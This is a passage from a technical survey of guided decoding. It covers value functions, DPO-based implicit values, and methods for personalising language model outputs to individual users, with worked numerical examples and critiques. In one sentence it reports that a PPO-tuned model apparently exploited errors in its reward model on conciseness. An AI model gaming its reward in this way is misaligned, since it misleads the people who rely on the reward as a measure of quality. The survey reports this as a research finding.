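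Any single sample is a noisy target, because the score depends on everything that came after the prefix. Mudgal and colleagues' alternative, CD-Q, uses the final reward only for complete responses. For every other prefix, the target is the scorer's own average prediction one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

$$\hat v(s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, V_\theta(s + a)$$

CD-Q can also learn from responses that another model or a person wrote, because its training target uses the base model's probabilities directly. But an error in a later prediction becomes part of the target for earlier ones.

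In a test that rewarded longer replies, CD-Q's predictions were much less noisy than those of the plain regression. Chunk-level search with CD-Q and 6 candidates per chunk did about as well as best-of-N with 50 complete responses. Results were weaker on real preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, where token-wise guidance with either scorer improved little on tuning methods, and chunk-level search helped substantially but did not match best-of-N.

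Part of the problem was that the two scorers had lost much of the preference information before they were used to guide decoding. A value function should agree with the reward model on complete responses, where nothing remains to predict. The reward model picked the annotators' preferred reply in 70.9% of test pairs, but the two scorers did so in only 62.9% and 63.1%.

### Learning from later predictions

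Han and colleagues also sample responses from the base model and score each with a reward model. They then train a separate value network by temporal-difference learning, or TD(λ), which blends the final reward with the network's own later predictions. The λ in this name has nothing to do with guidance strength, so it appears as $\eta$ below. For a prefix $s_t$ with $m$ tokens still to come, the target is

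$$(1-\eta)\sum_{n=1}^{m-1} \eta^{\,n-1}\, V_\theta(s_{t+n}) \;+\; \eta^{\,m-1}\, r(x,y)$$

With $\eta = 1$, only the final reward counts, as in the plain regression. With $\eta = 0$, the target is the prediction one token later. Han and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.95 for summaries and dialogue. At this setting, the actual reward makes up 38% of the target twenty tokens before the end, but only about 0.004% two hundred tokens before the end, where the network learns almost entirely from predictions at prefixes a few dozen tokens later. Setting $\eta$ to 0 made the results slightly worse in one test.

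Their main experiments concerned general preferences rather than personal ones (they also tested control of formality and length). For summaries, they trained value functions for three qualities: faithfulness to the source, coverage of its main ideas, and conciseness. GPT-4 compared guided summaries from a Llama 7B model with those from other methods, and the averages over the three qualities were:

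| Opponent | Win rate of VAS |
|---|---|
| The unguided base model | 75.0% |
| A model tuned with PPO | 60.1% |
| PPO with tree search | 57.0% |
| FUDGE | 59.7% |
| Best-of-N, 128 responses | 49.1% |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning method for tuning a model against a reward. On conciseness, the PPO model scored a higher reward than VAS but lost 56% of comparisons with it, which suggests that the PPO model exploited errors in the reward model. In dialogue, VAS won 55% of comparisons with a model tuned using DPO, the method behind most implicit value functions, and performed about as well as best-of-128.

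Some of the baselines were weaker than they could have been. Han and colleagues tried more than 20 settings but never got PPO to train stably on the dialogue data. In the summary test, FUDGE was trained on human labels rather than on the reward model. The tie with best-of-128 is the most informative result because that method uses the same reward model and needs no training that could go wrong.

They also tested directly whether better value estimates lead to better text. For each partial response in a held-out set, they generated ten completions and took the average reward as the correct value. They then trained value functions on different amounts of data:

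| Training examples | Mean squared error | Reward of guided text |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.852 | 0.287 |
| 64,000 | 0.811 | 0.355 |
| 96,000 | 0.676 | 0.411 |

Each increase in data reduced the error and raised the reward, but not in proportion. The first cut the error by 5% and added 0.068 to the reward, while the second cut the error by 17% and added only 0.056. Squared error is only a rough guide to how useful a value function is. If a value function overrates every continuation of a prefix by the same amount, its squared error rises, but the mistake cancels in the softmax. Only errors in the differences between candidates affect the choice of token.

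### Reusing the value model from PPO

PPO trains a value model alongside the language model and uses it to estimate which tokens improved the expected outcome. Developers usually discard it once tuning ends. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, keep it and use it to guide decoding from the tuned model it was trained with.

This value model predicts the final reward minus the remaining KL penalties, assuming the PPO-tuned model generates the rest of the response. If PPO had reached its exact optimum without discounting later rewards, this quantity would equal the soft value $V^*(s)$ relative to the untuned model. In practice, PPO stops short of the optimum, so further guidance could still improve the responses.

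Liu, Cohen and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search to look several tokens ahead before choosing each one. The decoder repeatedly explores a tree of possible continuations. Each exploration moves down the tree, favouring tokens with a high estimated value, a high probability and few earlier visits. It then adds a new prefix, scores it with the value model and updates the average values along the path. After the last exploration, the decoder chooses the next token based on how often the search visited each candidate.

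In one test, the model had to continue a negative text in a positive tone. Tree search raised the PPO model's success rate from 52% to 87%, while picking the best of 50 complete continuations with the same value model gave 51%. Human judges found the search output closer to the desired tone in 49% of comparisons and the plain PPO output closer in 27%. The gain was much smaller for helpful and harmless dialogue, where the average reward rose from 1.718 to 1.753.

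The dialogue experiment also supports the criticism of scoring partial text with a reward model. When the ordinary reward model replaced the value model in the search, the average reward fell to 1.700, slightly below that of PPO without search. Removing the search and sampling among the top candidates according to their values gave an average reward of only 0.895. This variant ignored the language model's probabilities once it had a shortlist, so it is not a fair test of token-wise guidance. By the paper's rough estimate, a search with 50 explorations per token takes 100 times as long as ordinary decoding, though reusing parts of the tree reduces that time.

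### Prefixes that the base model rarely writes

When a value function is trained on the base model's own text, guided decoding soon reaches prefixes that were rare in the training data, because guidance steers towards unusual, high-reward text. Training on more samples fixes this only slowly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* that value functions are inaccurate on such prefixes and that this limits how much reward guided decoding can achieve.

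A second problem would remain even with unlimited data. A regression on base-model text learns the plain value, which underrated token A in the earlier example because it does not account for the guidance applied to later tokens.

Iterative Value Refinement is their remedy for both. It samples four responses per prompt from the base model and trains a value function by regression on the final reward. It then uses that value function to guide the decoder as it generates new responses, scores them and trains again. In the example, guided decoding picks the good continuation of A 98% of the time, so after the second round the value function would give A about 0.98 and rank it above B, which is worth 0.6. This is higher than A's soft value of 0.83 because regression on reward leaves out the KL cost of the guidance that follows.

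Liu, Li and colleagues tested the value functions in a form of chunk-level search that keeps several drafts at once. The average rewards, some of them approximate, were:

| Value function | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model on partial text (ARGS) | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| Regression on final reward (FUDGE) | 4.05 | 2.7 |
| TD(λ) (VAS) | 4.15 | 2.7 |
| Iterative Value Refinement, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
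| Iterative Value Refinement, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The second round barely changed the figure for summaries but added 0.3 for dialogue, and a third round brought the dialogue figure to 3.15. The two-round method beat the unguided model in 77.5% of dialogue comparisons judged by GPT-4, while VAS did so in 68.5%, FUDGE in 64.9% and a model tuned with DPO in 72.5%.

By their estimate, two rounds also took eight times as much training computation as FUDGE or VAS, so the comparison isn't entirely even. Still, sampling five responses per prompt in the first round was only slightly better than sampling four, so more base-model text would probably not have produced the same improvement in dialogue.

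Another experiment, on resisting harmful requests, fits the idea that variety in the training text helps. Liu, Li and colleagues trained one value function on text from a safety-tuned Llama 3 8B and another on text from a version without safety tuning. They then used each to guide the version without safety tuning. The share of safe responses rose from 65% to 81% with the first value function and to 86% with the second. They suggest that the second did better because its training data covered a wider range of responses, but they did not test that explanation, and the evaluation used only 200 prompts.

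Trained value functions do not always outperform ARGS. On Reddit summaries, Rashid and colleagues found that the regression method from Controlled Decoding averaged only 0.32, while ARGS averaged 1.57. They used token-wise guidance and a much older base model, whereas Liu, Li and colleagues used chunk-level search. A poorly trained explicit value function can evidently do worse than a reward model applied to text it was not meant to score.

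### Values in a tuned model's probabilities

The implicit route starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a tuning method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO learns from pairs of responses without training a separate reward model. Its derivation rearranges the exact solution for whole responses, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the model before tuning:

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

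The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the intractable term $\log Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with a trainable model $\pi_\theta$ gives the DPO loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

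This is the usual reward-model loss, with the log-probability ratio in place of the score. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the tuned language model as a by-product of training a reward model.

The same ratio gives values for single tokens. Taking logarithms of the exact token-wise rule and multiplying by $\tau$ gives

$$\tau \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = V^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

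The log-ratio is therefore the change in soft value from writing token $a$, divided by $\tau$, and it is positive when the token improves the response's prospects. It doesn't give $V^*(s)$ itself, but decoding doesn't require it. Adding the changes over a whole response cancels the intermediate values and leaves $r(x,y) - V^*(x)$, where $V^*(x) = \tau \log Z(x)$. A partial sum leaves the current state's value minus $V^*(x)$. Since $V^*(x)$ is the same for every reply to one prompt, partial sums can rank unfinished drafts.

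Reading values off a tuned model avoids the problem with Rashid and colleagues' reward model, which scored every partial response 0. A language model's probability for an opening must equal the total probability of all the responses that begin with it, so tuning that makes warm replies more likely overall must also make their openings more likely. However, DPO learns directly only from the responses in its training pairs, so the values of other text depend on how well the network generalises.

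Autoregressive reward models have the same property by design. They score a response by summing one term per token, so they can also score a partial response. GenARM is one example. Berdoz and colleagues group it with methods that read values off a pair of models, and write that these methods differ mainly in how they estimate the reward for each token.

### Adding the difference to another model

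If the tuned model itself writes the response, its probabilities already include the value difference. The implicit route becomes useful when a third model does the writing, as when the difference between a small tuned model and its reference guides a larger base model:

$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi_0(a \mid s) + c\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\big]$$

The log-ratio already contains the factor $1/\tau$, so $c = 1$ corresponds to the guidance strength of the exact solution. Emulated fine-tuning uses this rule to imitate the effect of tuning the large model, and proxy-tuning uses the same arithmetic. DExperts, an earlier, related method, uses the difference between an "expert" and an "anti-expert". If both came from the same reference model through DPO-style tuning, their difference would combine two value functions, adding the expert's and subtracting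 the anti-expert's.

Take the reply to the panicking presenter again, with three possible openings. Suppose a small model tuned for warmth has doubled its probability for "That" and halved its probability for "You". With $c = 1$, the large base model's probabilities change as follows:

| Token | Small reference | Small tuned model | Log-ratio | Large base model | Guided base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
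| You | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| That | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Practice | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.29 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

"That" becomes the most likely opening, although its probability is lower than in the small tuned model because the large model initially gave "You" a higher probability. With $c = 2$, the probability of "That" would rise to 82%. At $\tau = 0.25$, the log-ratio of 0.69 means that writing "That" adds 0.17 to the soft value.

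The example also shows that transfer between models introduces error. The ratios of tuned to reference probability average exactly 1 when weighted by the small reference model's probabilities, as they must for the values to be consistent, but 0.89 when weighted by the large model's. This is a Bellman error of about 11% at a single token, which in theory could compound over a long response.

Implicit values have a practical advantage over explicit ones at this step. One run of each small model gives a log-ratio for every token in the vocabulary, whereas a network that outputs one number per prefix has to score each candidate separately.

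### When the difference is a reliable value

The equation for single tokens holds for $\pi^*$, the exact optimum of the tuning objective, which a real tuned model only approximates. The tuned model's log-ratios are always exact values for some reward, but the further the model is from the optimum, the less that reward resembles the one in the preference data. The multiplier $c$ can correct log-ratios that are all too small by the same factor. For example, if tuning stopped early and every log-ratio is half as large as it should be, setting $c = 2$ restores the right guidance, but no multiplier can help on prompts where the model learned nothing from tuning.

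The log-ratio can be especially misleading for rare tokens. If tuning raises a token's probability from 0.001% to 0.005%, its log-ratio is 1.6, more than twice that of "That" in the example, even though the change may be noise. Berdoz and colleagues rank tokens by the log-ratio alone, so they first discard every token less than a tenth as probable as the tuned model's most likely token. With Llama 8B and the Skywork preference data, this method received an average reward of 19.27 from an independent reward model, compared with 13.64 for greedy decoding from the DPO-tuned model.

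A form of emulated fine-tuning that multiplied the log-ratio by four reached 15.57 in the same test. It used the model's untuned version as the base, so it tested amplification, not transfer to a different model.

Berdoz and colleagues also collected 502 comparisons from 40 people, using responses from a 3B model. Participants preferred the new method to greedy decoding from the DPO model 58.7% of the time, and to emulated fine-tuning 70.8% of the time. Emulated fine-tuning therefore did worse against the new method than greedy decoding did, although it had earned a higher reward than greedy decoding with this model too. Amplifying an implicit value can evidently raise a reward model's score without pleasing readers more.

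The reference also has to be the model that tuning started from. When Berdoz and colleagues instead subtracted the log-probabilities of smaller, separately tuned Llama models, the average reward on Skywork fell from 19.27 to 13.08 with a 1B model and to 10.88 with a 3B model, and neither beat greedy decoding. The difference in log-probabilities between unrelated models reflects preference tuning along with every other difference in their training and size.

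In theory, the tuning method shouldn't matter, because PPO with a KL penalty has the same optimum as DPO, so a perfectly trained PPO model would give the same log-ratios. But Berdoz and colleagues report mixed results with PPO-tuned models. They attribute this to PPO optimising against an external reward, which doesn't preserve the probability gap that their method relies on.

Finally, the models must share a vocabulary, because the rule adds three numbers for the same token. This is impossible if the large model treats "stressful" as one token and the small models split it into "stress" and "ful". Explicit value functions can avoid this restriction by taking the candidate text as input and splitting it into their own tokens. Yang and Klein's classifiers shared GPT-2's vocabulary, but Han and colleagues guided GPT-3.5 with a value function built on Pythia 1B, an open model with a different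 vocabulary.

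## How one person's preferences enter the value function

A value function trained on pooled preferences scores candidate tokens the same way for every reader. To personalise it, a system has to keep some record of the person and use it to adjust those scores. The record may be as small as two numbers or as large as a set of extra model weights. Its form determines what the person has to supply: a stated preference, a dozen choices between responses, or a body of their own writing.

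### Preference weights over shared value functions

Suppose a developer has trained one value function for warmth and another for brevity, and all users share them. The system stores two preference weights per person. At each step it adds

$$\lambda \sum_j w_j V_j(s,a)$$

to the logit of candidate $a$, where $V_j$ is the value function for quality $j$ and $w_j$ is the person's weight on it.

Now let two people ask for help with tomorrow's presentation. One mostly wants warmth and has weights of 0.8 on warmth and 0.2 on brevity. The other has the same weights reversed. With $\lambda = 3$, the same base model and the same two value functions give them different replies:

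| Opening | Base probability | Warmth value | Brevity value | Probability for the warmth-minded reader | Probability for the brevity-minded reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| That | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Practice | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

For the reader who prefers warmth, "That" has a combined value of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the decoder adds 2.22 to its logit. It adds only 0.90 to the logit of "You". For the other reader, "Practice" has the highest combined value, 0.72, but "You" stays ahead because the base model gave it a higher logit and its combined value, 0.60, is only 0.12 lower.

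The weights mean little unless the scores have comparable scales. If brevity scores ran from 0 to 10, a weight of 0.2 on brevity would outweigh 0.8 on warmth. The method also needs a source for the weights. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out that methods of this kind, including VAS and Controlled Decoding, assume that the reward functions already exist and that users state their own preferences.

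A weighted sum can't express every preference. For example, three replies might be available: a warm but long one that scores 1 for warmth and 0 for brevity, a brief but cold one that scores 0 for warmth and 1 for brevity, and a compromise that scores 0.4 on both. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the compromise always has a weighted score of 0.4, while the higher-scoring of the other two gets at least 0.5, so no such weights can describe a person who likes the compromise best.

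### Why plain values add and soft values do not

The example adds values as if this were always allowed. For plain base-model values it is, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\sum_j w_j r_j(x,y)\Big] = \sum_j w_j V^0_j(s)$$

The soft value of the mixed reward is

$$V^*_w(s) = \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[e^{\sum_j w_j r_j(x,y)/\tau}\Big]$$

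and the exponential inside the average prevents it from splitting into separate soft values.

Suppose replies are scored for warmth and brevity. Opening A leads half the time to a warm, long reply that scores 1 for warmth and 0 for brevity, and half the time to a cold, brief one with the scores reversed. Opening B always leads to a reply that scores 0.6 on both. For a reader who weights the two equally, every continuation of A scores 0.5 and every continuation of B scores 0.6, so B is better. But at $\tau = 0.25$, A has a soft value of 0.83 for each attribute separately, and so also for their weighted sum. If the base model finds the two openings equally likely, adding the weighted soft values gives A a probability of 72%, while the exact rule gives it 40%.

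The error arises because each soft value is calculated as if later guidance will optimise for one quality alone. Opening A can lead to a warm reply or a brief one, but not to one that is both. When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the weighted sum of soft values is never below the true soft value, so the error always favours openings whose different continuations suit different preferences.

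Implicit value functions have the same problem, because the log-ratio between a tuned model and its reference is a difference of soft values. The derivation in *Drift* starts with a correct formula for whole responses, which multiplies each response's probability by a weighted product of ratios. It then applies the same weights to the ratios for single tokens. This step is an approximation, because rescaling the probabilities at every prefix changes the distribution over whole responses. The two formulas agree at the last token, where every value is the reward.

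### A weight vector predicted from a sentence

Few people could say whether they weigh warmth at 0.7 or 0.8. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, let the user state a preference in words, such as "expert and comprehensive", and train a network to turn the words into weights. They write the reward for adding token $a$ to prefix $s$ under preference $p$ as

$$R(p,s,a) = \mathbf{w}_p^\top \phi(s,a)$$

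Here $\phi$ is a vector of text features that is the same for everyone, and $\mathbf{w}_p$ measures how desirable each feature is to this person. If a fixed model writes the rest of the response, the expected future reward is $\mathbf{w}_p^\top \psi(s,a)$, where $\psi$ is the expected sum of the features from this token on. In reinforcement learning, $\psi$ is called the successor features. The features' contributions add up as before, with learned features in place of warmth and brevity.

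Chen and colleagues obtain the features by the implicit route. They tune a copy of Llama 3 8B and use the log-ratios between the copy's token probabilities and the original's. Training uses the DPO loss with the weight vector inside it, and has two stages:

1. They hold $\mathbf{w}_p$ constant for all preferences and tune the copy, which learns general features.
2. They freeze the copy and train only a small added layer, which reads the stated preference and outputs $\mathbf{w}_p$.

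The training sources contain about 225,000 examples, labelled for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness, humour and verbosity. Each prompt begins with a statement of the preference. A new user supplies one sentence and makes no choices. At each token, the decoder takes the base model's 10 most probable candidates, adds the weighted log-ratio to each log-probability, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

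The derivation is too quick to treat successor features as the same for everyone. That holds only if the same model generates the rest of the response for everyone. The best continuation for a reader who wants warmth differs from the best one for a reader who wants brevity, so their optimal successor features differ too. PAD uses one shared set, which is another approximation.

The paper also gives a bound for preferences that were absent from training. Suppose the optimal values are known for preferences $\mathbf{w}_1, \dots, \mathbf{w}_n$, and the decoder always takes the token with the highest value under any of them. For a new preference, the theorem limits the shortfall in expected reward to

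$$H\, \phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert \mathbf{w}_{n+1} - \mathbf{w}_j \rVert$$

where $H$ is the length of the response and $\phi_{\max}$ is the size of the largest feature vector. The idea is sensible: a new preference close to a familiar one should be easy to serve.

The bound as stated is too small. Suppose each token sets a single feature to +1 or −1. The only known preference gives this feature a weight of −0.01, so the decoder always picks −1. A new person gives it a weight of 0.09, which is 0.1 away. Over 100 tokens, this person gets −9 instead of a possible 9, a loss of 18, but the theorem allows a loss of at most 10. Doubling the bound fixes this. The bound also applies to a different procedure from PAD's, which inserts the predicted weights for the new preference directly, and it does not account for errors in predicting those weights from a sentence.

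### Weights inferred from a few choices

PReF, a method from Shenfeld and colleagues, learns both a set of response qualities and each person's weights on them from choices between responses, so it needs no description of what the person likes. It models user $i$'s reward for a finished response $y$ to prompt $x$ as $\mathbf{w}_i^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ measures the qualities and $\mathbf{w}_i$ contains the user's weights. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts the rewards for two responses into the probability that the user prefers one to the other.

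The training data form a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses, and the user's choice in each cell. PReF fits a short vector for each user and each pair so that their products predict the choices. This is hard to optimise because both vectors are unknown. For example, doubling every user vector and halving every pair vector leaves the predictions unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table with a few underlying factors, and then penalise large user vectors. Without that starting point, results varied much more between training runs, especially for new users.

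The table is useful only if different people judge the same pairs. PRISM, a dataset of choices by about 1,500 people from around the world, lacks this overlap, so synthetic judgements were added to reach 50 per prompt.

When a new user arrives, the features stay fixed and only the weights are unknown. Estimating them is an ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best answer. PReF picks each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two responses' features, it looks for the pair with the largest

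$$\sqrt{\Delta^\top M^{-1} \Delta}, \qquad M = bI + \sum_{k} p_k(1-p_k)\,\Delta_k \Delta_k^\top$$

where $k$ runs over the questions asked so far, $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first response, and $b$ is a constant.

Suppose $b = 1$ and the user has answered eight questions about pairs that differ by one point in warmth and not at all in brevity, each with a predicted probability of 50%. The entry of $M$ for warmth is then 1 + 8 × 0.25 = 3, and the entry for brevity is still 1. Another warmth question would score 0.58 and a brevity question would score 1, so PReF selects the brevity question. Questions with more predictable answers add less to $M$. At a predicted probability of 95%, a question adds 0.05 instead of 0.25.

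Guided decoding can write the pair of responses when it is needed, with one towards each end of the chosen direction. In one test, 15 questions selected this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. More base functions capture finer differences but require more answers. With 40 answers per person, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little gain from using more than six.

PReF produces a reward for finished responses, not a value function. Its experiments used this reward with best-of-N sampling or VAS. Because plain values are additive, a developer can train one value function per base reward function, once, and serve each new user by combining these value functions with that person's weights.

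New users remain the difficult case. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), which proposes a successor to PReF, compared methods on simulated users. When those users were very diverse, PReF scored 94.4 for users in the training data and 81.1 for new ones, while a plain Bradley–Terry baseline scored 90.5 for new ones. When the users were more similar, PReF's two scores were closer, at 94.3 and 90.4.

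### Named attributes

*Drift* starts with 41 named attributes, such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical", instead of learning the qualities. A small language model scores a response for each attribute without any training. It computes the response's log-probability once after the instruction "You are an AI assistant" and once after "You are an emotional AI assistant", and the difference is the score for "emotional". The score measures what the small model associates with the word, which may not be what the user means by it.

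The person supplies 50 to 100 choices, according to the abstract of the published version of *Drift*. For each choice, the method subtracts the rejected response's attribute scores from the chosen one's, then sums these differences over all choices to get a vector $\mathbf{d}$. The preference weights are the unit vector $\mathbf{p}$ that maximises $\mathbf{d}^\top \mathbf{p}$, which is $\mathbf{d}/\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert$. If the chosen responses score on average 3 points higher than the rejected ones for "concise" and 4 points higher for "emotional", and these are the only attributes, the weights are 0.6 and 0.8.

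The method is fast because it needs no optimisation, but it has drawbacks. Average leads of 0.3 and 0.4 would give the same weights of 0.6 and 0.8, so someone whose choices show barely any pattern gets guidance as strong as someone with very firm preferences. Overlapping attributes also count twice. If a person likes short replies, "concise" and "direct" may both get full credit for the same evidence, whereas a regression would divide the credit between them. A few choices with very large score differences can dominate the sum, because the derivation replaces the Bradley–Terry likelihood with the raw differences. This doesn't change the best weights for a single choice, but it does for several.

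For decoding, *Drift* keeps the seven attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative. A negative weight steers the response away from the attribute. At every token, the small model runs once with the plain instruction and once for each attribute, eight runs in total. The decoder then weights the difference between each attribute run and the plain run, and adds these weighted differences to the base model's logits.

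These seven weights apply to every question the person asks. The method of Yu and colleagues, EXACT, instead stores a separate set of attributes for each past question. For each choice it looks for the set $A$ that maximises

$$\log \pi_0(y_c \mid x, A) - \log \pi_0(y_r \mid x, A)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and the prompt lists the attributes in $A$. The search is greedy: it adds the attribute that helps most, then the one that helps most given the first, and so on. Picking four attributes out of 41 this way takes 158 evaluations, compared with 101,270 for every possible set of four. Because the attributes sit in the prompt together, "direct" should add little once "concise" is there, so EXACT is less likely than *Drift* to count the same evidence twice.

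EXACT reuses the attributes of the most similar past question when it answers a new one. Yu and colleagues prove that if a person wants different things on different topics, pooling all of their choices can leave an error that no amount of data removes. Retrieval reduces this error when the topics are distinct enough and the history is large enough. But with retrieval, one careless choice can determine the style of every later answer on that topic.

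A reward model can also vary its weights with the prompt. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) combine several small scorers, called experts, using weights that a router network computes from the prompt. To personalise the model, they retrain only the router, on 50 examples from the person. This improved results by 25.81 points when the experts had been trained to specialise, but by only 9.57 points when the same architecture had been trained without that pressure. Reweighting evidently achieves little if all the experts give similar scores. This is a reward model, not a decoding method, but its router reads only the prompt, so the weights stay constant while a response is being written and the experts' plain values could still be added together using those weights.

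### One classifier for several qualities

Running a small model eight times per token is slow, and each added attribute requires more runs. In *CLIPer*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier with 160 million parameters that scores every token in the vocabulary for all six qualities in a single pass: elementary level, PhD level, concise, verbose, playful and harsh. To create the training text, they had a 7B model write 16 responses for each quality and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest. The classifier learned to identify, from every prefix, which quality the text was written for.

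The system stores which qualities a person has selected, and the user provides no choices or writing. The next-token rule extends the one in FUDGE:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s) \prod_{c} P(c \mid s + a)^{\alpha_c}$$

where the product runs over the selected qualities and $\alpha_c$ is the strength of each. Su and colleagues tuned the strengths on sample prompts, not for individual users.

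The product assumes that qualities are independent given the text so far, so knowing that a reply is playful does not change the probability that it is concise. If that is true and every strength is 1, soft values add, and the rule is exact for an accurate classifier. But playful replies may well tend to run long. The classifier also fits the assumption badly, because its six probabilities sum to one, as if each text could have only one quality. A reply that is equally concise and playful can score at most 0.5 on each. Its product is still higher, at 0.25, than the 0.045 of a reply that scores 0.9 on one and 0.05 on the other.

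### A personal adapter

All the methods above describe a person in terms of qualities that other people share. Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, give each user an adapter instead, a small set of extra parameters trained on that person's own writing while the original weights stay fixed. Their method, CoPe, then compares the adapted model $\pi_{\text{user}}$ with the original at every token and picks the candidate with the highest

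$$\log \pi_{\text{user}}(a \mid s) - \alpha \log \pi_0(a \mid s)$$

It considers only tokens whose probability under the adapted model is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

For $\alpha$ below 1, this is the implicit rule from the previous section with a multiplier of $c = 1/(1-\alpha)$ on the log-ratio. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary greedy decoding from the adapted model, and setting it to 0.5 doubles the adapter's effect. Suppose the original model gives "You" a probability of 0.67 and "That" 0.24, and the adapted model gives them 0.45 and 0.40. The adapted model alone would still open with "You". With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores are −0.60 for "You" and −0.20 for "That", so the reply opens with "That".

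A person's writing contains no rejected responses, so Bu and colleagues generate them. For each prompt, they sample three texts from the model as it was before personal tuning, then use the adapted model's log-ratio to select the one least like the person's writing as the rejected response. They then train the adapter further with DPO, using the person's real text as the chosen response. This method doesn't need other users' writing for negative examples.

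The first round of training only trains the model to imitate the person's text, with no reward and no explicit KL penalty. Bu and colleagues argue that the adapter's small size keeps the tuned model close to the original, so the log-ratio can still act as a reward. This rewards sounding like the person, which suits the tasks they chose, such as drafting someone's reviews or headlines. But people don't necessarily want to read what they would write. Someone who writes two-line reviews may still like long, careful answers.

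### Learning during the conversation

New users have no history to train an adapter on. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, learn a personal reward from choices that the user makes along the way. The system keeps a small neural network for each person, which scores text from the output of a fixed embedding model, together with the choices so far. In each round the decoder writes two responses side by side. For one it takes the token with the highest

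$$\pi_0(a \mid s) + \omega\, r(s + a)$$

where $r$ is the network's score and $\omega$ sets its influence. For the other it adds a bonus for candidates whose reward is uncertain, measured by how far they differ from the first response in directions that earlier comparisons haven't covered. PReF selects its questions by similar reasoning. The user picks one response, and the network retrains on all the choices in the background. Once it has learned enough, the system can freeze the network and write only the first kind of response.

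The rule adds the reward to the token's probability rather than its log-probability. Tokens with probabilities of 1% and 0.001% therefore differ by only about 0.01, so a reward lead of 0.01 cancels a thousandfold difference in probability. The decoder relies on a shortlist of the 40 most probable tokens for each response to keep out the worst candidates. The network also learns from finished responses but scores unfinished ones, so Rashid and colleagues' objection to ARGS applies here too.

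Qu and colleagues cite two guarantees. The first covers neural networks that learn from comparisons between whole items. The second, from Shin and colleagues, covers token-by-token decoding but assumes that ratings depend linearly on known features. Neither covers a neural network that scores tokens one at a time. In the experiments, GPT-4o made the users' choices.

*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also describes its method as online learning, but the method carries nothing over from one turn to the next. The user states a preference in the prompt. For each token, the method computes the next-token distribution with the preference in the prompt, $\pi_{\text{pref}}$, and without it, $\pi_0$. It then improves the distribution over several rounds, rewarding tokens that the preference makes more likely and penalising drift from $\pi_{\text{pref}}$.

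Zhang and colleagues give a closed formula for each round, and working through it shows that the procedure is simpler than it looks. After any number of rounds $T$, the result is

$$\log \pi_T(a) = \log \pi_0(a \mid s) + m_T\big[\log \pi_{\text{pref}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_0(a \mid s)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The multiplier $m_T$ depends only on the settings and the number of rounds, so it is the same for every token and every user. With a reward weight of 1, a drift penalty of 2 and a learning rate of 10, it starts at 1, rises to 1.48, 1.62 and 1.68 over the next three rounds, and approaches 2. Amulet therefore amounts to preference prompting with the prompt's effect multiplied by a constant, which a developer could set directly.

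### When differences among users help

Methods with shared features learn those features from some people's choices and use them for other people. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when this works, because studies disagree on whether personalised rewards beat a shared one. Kang uses the same model as PReF, and the system has to learn both the features and each user's weights.

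Suppose every user in the data has weights of 0.8 on warmth and 0.2 on brevity. If the learned features overstate a reply's warmth by 0.1 and understate its brevity by 0.4, the errors cancel in the reward (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0), so these users' choices can't reveal them. The errors would show up with a user who had the opposite weights, because the reward for that person would be 0.30 too low.

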